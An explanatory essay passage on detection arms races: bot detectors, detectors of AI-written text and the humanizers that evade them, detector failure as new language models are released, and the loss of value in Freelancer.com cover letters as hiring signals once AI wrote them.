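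Early detectors examined each account separately, looking for signs such as few followers or repeated messages. After bot operators learned to imitate normal profiles, Cresci and other researchers began examining groups of accounts. A hundred accounts can each look human and still be detectable because they post and share in nearly the same sequence. Language models make it easy to vary what each account writes, though the accounts must still promote the same product or candidate to be useful to their owner. Both sides have changed tactics, but no platform has kept its old detector running on some of its users to measure how many bots the new one stopped.

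### Detectors of AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text scores each passage and flags it if the score passes a threshold. It can miss AI text or wrongly flag a person's own writing, which may lead to a false accusation of cheating. Since 2023, students and marketers have been able to buy *humanizers*, tools that reword AI text so that detectors don't flag it.

Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025), in *DAMAGE*, measured how humanizers affect GPTZero, a widely used detector. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, GPTZero caught 99.7% of AI-written academic texts, but only about 60% after humanizers had reworded them. Masrour and colleagues, who work for the rival company Pangram, also retrained their own detector. They ran both human and AI documents through humanizers and kept the original labels, so that the detector would learn to ignore the rewording instead of treating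 it as a sign of AI. They report that this worked even on humanizers missing from the training data. But when they also trained on output from low-quality humanizers, the detector flagged many more human texts, so they excluded that output.

Independent tests of these companies' detectors disagree widely. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used reviews, news, blogs, novels and résumés. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 642 academic abstracts, which an AI model had either polished or written from scratch.

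| Study | Detector | AI text missed before rewording | Missed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masrour and colleagues | GPTZero | 0.3% | about 40% |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | up to 7% | about half or more in most genres |
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | up to 2% | slightly more |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 38–44% | 96% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 14–19% | 97–98% |

The two independent studies of Pangram used different humanizers, kinds of text and versions of the detector, so they don't show that humanizers defeated it between 2025 and 2026. The choice of humanizer alone can determine the result. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analysed the scores that seven detectors gave to the output of 11 commercial humanizers. The average probability of human authorship ranged from 0.13 for the least effective humanizer to 0.96 for the most effective.

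A student who rewords an essay to evade a detector may also introduce errors, such as wrong dates. In the same audit, every tool changed or dropped a number, name or quotation in at least 35% of the documents that contained one. Many of the quotations were only sample phrases, but with quotations excluded, 10 of the 11 tools still altered a number or name in at least a fifth of the documents.

The rate of false accusations is easiest to measure on texts written before ChatGPT. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 such passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, including 10% of the fiction passages. All three caught nearly all AI text written from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% when the AI imitated a particular author.

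Nobody knows how many accusations of AI use are false for recent writing. In the study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 15% and 9%, respectively, of those from 2023 to 2025. Many of the flagged writers may have used AI, but some may write in a style that detectors associate with it. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of chemistry ones. It also flagged 64% to 80% of abstracts that a person had written and an AI model had then polished. A student who openly uses AI to improve their English may therefore be more likely to be accused than one who has AI write the whole essay and then disguises it.

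Pangram says it has models that detect humanized text almost perfectly, but it doesn't release them because they flag more human writing as AI-generated. So how much humanized text goes undetected depends partly on how many false accusations the company will accept.

### Detectors and new language models

Detectors can also fail when nobody is trying to evade them. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that people had written before 2019. They trained detectors on the results and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. They could then compare retraining policies on the same texts, which is rarely possible with records of deployed systems.

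A detector trained on the same model version it was tested on typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. One retrained on that version and all earlier ones from the same company caught 99.3%. In practice, journals receive text from a new model before anyone has retrained the detector on it. Detectors trained only on earlier versions caught at least 85% of rewrites from 18 of the 20 versions tested this way, but only 26.6% from GPT-5 and 3.8% from Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the study. Both models differed unusually strongly in vocabulary from their predecessors.

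A detector can thus work well through several releases and then fail at the next one, so its age is a poor guide to whether it still works. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught almost nothing from GPT-5 onwards, while one trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of rewrites by the much later Qwen3.8. Retraining only on new models also makes detectors miss text from older ones. Detectors trained on OpenAI's latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Spam filters that dropped their old rules had a similar weakness.

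The obvious remedy is to cover every version, but this forces a choice between errors. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 23 specialised detectors running side by side, where one alarm was enough to flag an abstract, with a single detector trained on a mixture of all versions. They also tested Pangram's commercial detector:

| Screening method | Human abstracts wrongly flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
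|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors side by side | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| One detector trained on all versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| Pangram | 0.02% | 79.8% |

When the 23 detectors were made stricter, so that together they flagged about as few human abstracts as the single detector, the group still missed one in six Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

These differences matter because institutions now act on detectors' results. In 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS screened one of its tracks with Pangram and rejected 178 submissions without review. These were 18.4% of the total, which implies about 967 submissions. If people had written all of them without AI, and the error rates for abstracts also applied to whole papers, the side-by-side detectors would have wrongly flagged about 115, the single detector about 8 and Pangram probably none. If some papers were AI-written, Pangram would have missed more of them than the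 other detectors.

The change in this experiment came from AI companies releasing new models for reasons unrelated to the detector. The writers didn't react to the detector, so this is concept drift with an outside cause. A university whose detector catches fewer essays each year can't tell from that alone whether its students have become better at evading it or have just updated their software.

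### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

The best evidence on job applications comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs such as building a web page. Each bid includes a price and a short proposal that serves as a cover letter. Before language models, a proposal that addressed the details of the job took time to write, which made it informative. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more closely to the job, and that hired workers who had put more effort into their proposals were more likely to complete the job successfully.

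Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade how well each proposal for a coding job was customised to the advertisement. Before language models became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more customised improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. In bids after March 2024, it was worth only $14.85, although the average proposal had become more customised. Among workers who used the website's own AI tool, those who spent the least time on their proposals had the most customised ones. Customisation also no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job.

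That AI tool, introduced in April 2023, was available only to workers on certain paid plans. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used the other workers as a comparison group. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the advertisement. Access to the tool increased tailoring by 19%, and workers who had previously written the most generic letters gained most. Access may also have made employers about 5% more likely to contact the worker, but this result didn't hold under stricter checks.

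Employers adjusted quickly. The link between tailoring and being contacted weakened by 52% after the launch, starting in the first month, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers who had hired before discounted tailored letters more than newcomers did. This part of the study has no comparison group, because the tool changed the market for everybody. GPT-4 had also appeared a month earlier, so some of the decline may be due to AI in general.

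Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and applicants who wrote their own letters also lost some of the benefit of tailoring them. Tailoring became 36% less valuable in letters written without the tool and 70% less valuable in letters written with it.

Employers turned from letters to workers' records, and the link between a worker's reputation score on the site and being contacted grew 22% stronger. A reputation is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have one. It may also be a weak substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other characteristics employers can see explain only about 3% of the differences in ability between workers.

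They also simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, partly because workers could compete only on price. Cui and colleagues found no such change in total hiring or wages in the months after the launch, but their data end in September 2023, when letters still carried some information.

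Both studies use the same website, where most jobs are small and most employers never hire the same person twice. The evidence on ordinary employers is mainly anecdotal. LinkedIn reported a 45% rise in applications in a year, which many people attribute to AI, and news stories describe companies returning to in-person interviews. Neither shows whether these companies choose better or worse employees than before.

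### When adapting becomes cheaper for both sides

Cheaper gaming doesn't necessarily mean that people spend less on it. In the earlier example of a bank that commits to a cut-off of 6, inflating a score costs 2 per point, as much as a loan is worth, so applicants add at most one point. If AI halves the cost, they can add two, and the bank needs a cut-off of 7:

| Cost per point | Cut-off needed | Reliable borrowers who must inflate | Spending per applicant, averaged over everyone |
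|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 20% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 7 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 100% | 0.50 |

As the cost of gaming falls, more of the honest borrowers inflate their scores, and total spending rises. If 10 is the highest possible score, no cut-off can separate honest borrowers from future defaulters once the cost drops below 0.4, because some defaulters can then reach 10 too. When gaming is almost free, everyone can show a perfect score, so the bank stops using the score and spending on gaming falls to zero. Cover letters on Freelancer.com seem to have moved a long way towards this last stage without passing through the middle stage of high spending, because AI so suddenly reduced the effort of writing them.

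Cover letters were also more fragile than the bank's scores, which stay informative if everyone inflates them equally. A tailored letter was informative because good workers found it more worthwhile to write one than weaker workers did. When AI made tailoring easy for everybody, it removed the difference that employers had relied on, so retraining had no signal left to recover.

AI also lets operators respond faster. Suppose spammers find a new trick every 30 days and a filter needs 3 days to learn it, so spammers have a working trick 10% of the time. If both become ten times faster, that share stays at 10%, but each side changes tactics ten times as often. But if spammers find a new trick every 3 days while the filter still has to wait 3 days for reliable labels, spammers always have a working trick.

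Much therefore depends on whether AI can supply the labels as well as do the retraining. It can for detectors of AI text, since a company can have each new model write thousands of examples on the day of its release. A bank still has to wait for customers to notice a fraud, and an employer has to wait for a new worker to finish the job. AI also can't make a false accusation less harmful. In Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment, adding a specialised detector for each new model took few resources, but the share of human-written abstracts that the full set wrongly flagged rose from 1.4% with one detector to 11.9% with 23.

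Employers can also write with AI, but this doesn't necessarily benefit anyone. Cui and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and Horton in which AI helped employers on a similar website write job advertisements. The employers posted more jobs, but no more of them led to a hire.

Institutions can instead rely on signals that AI doesn't make easier to fake, such as a worker's past jobs, a website's history or the age of an account. These take time to build, but people can buy or steal them. Some of the review spam that Bevendorff and colleagues found was on established websites whose owners had probably sold them or lost them to hijackers. If AI makes every other signal easier to fake, such websites and accounts will become more valuable to spammers.
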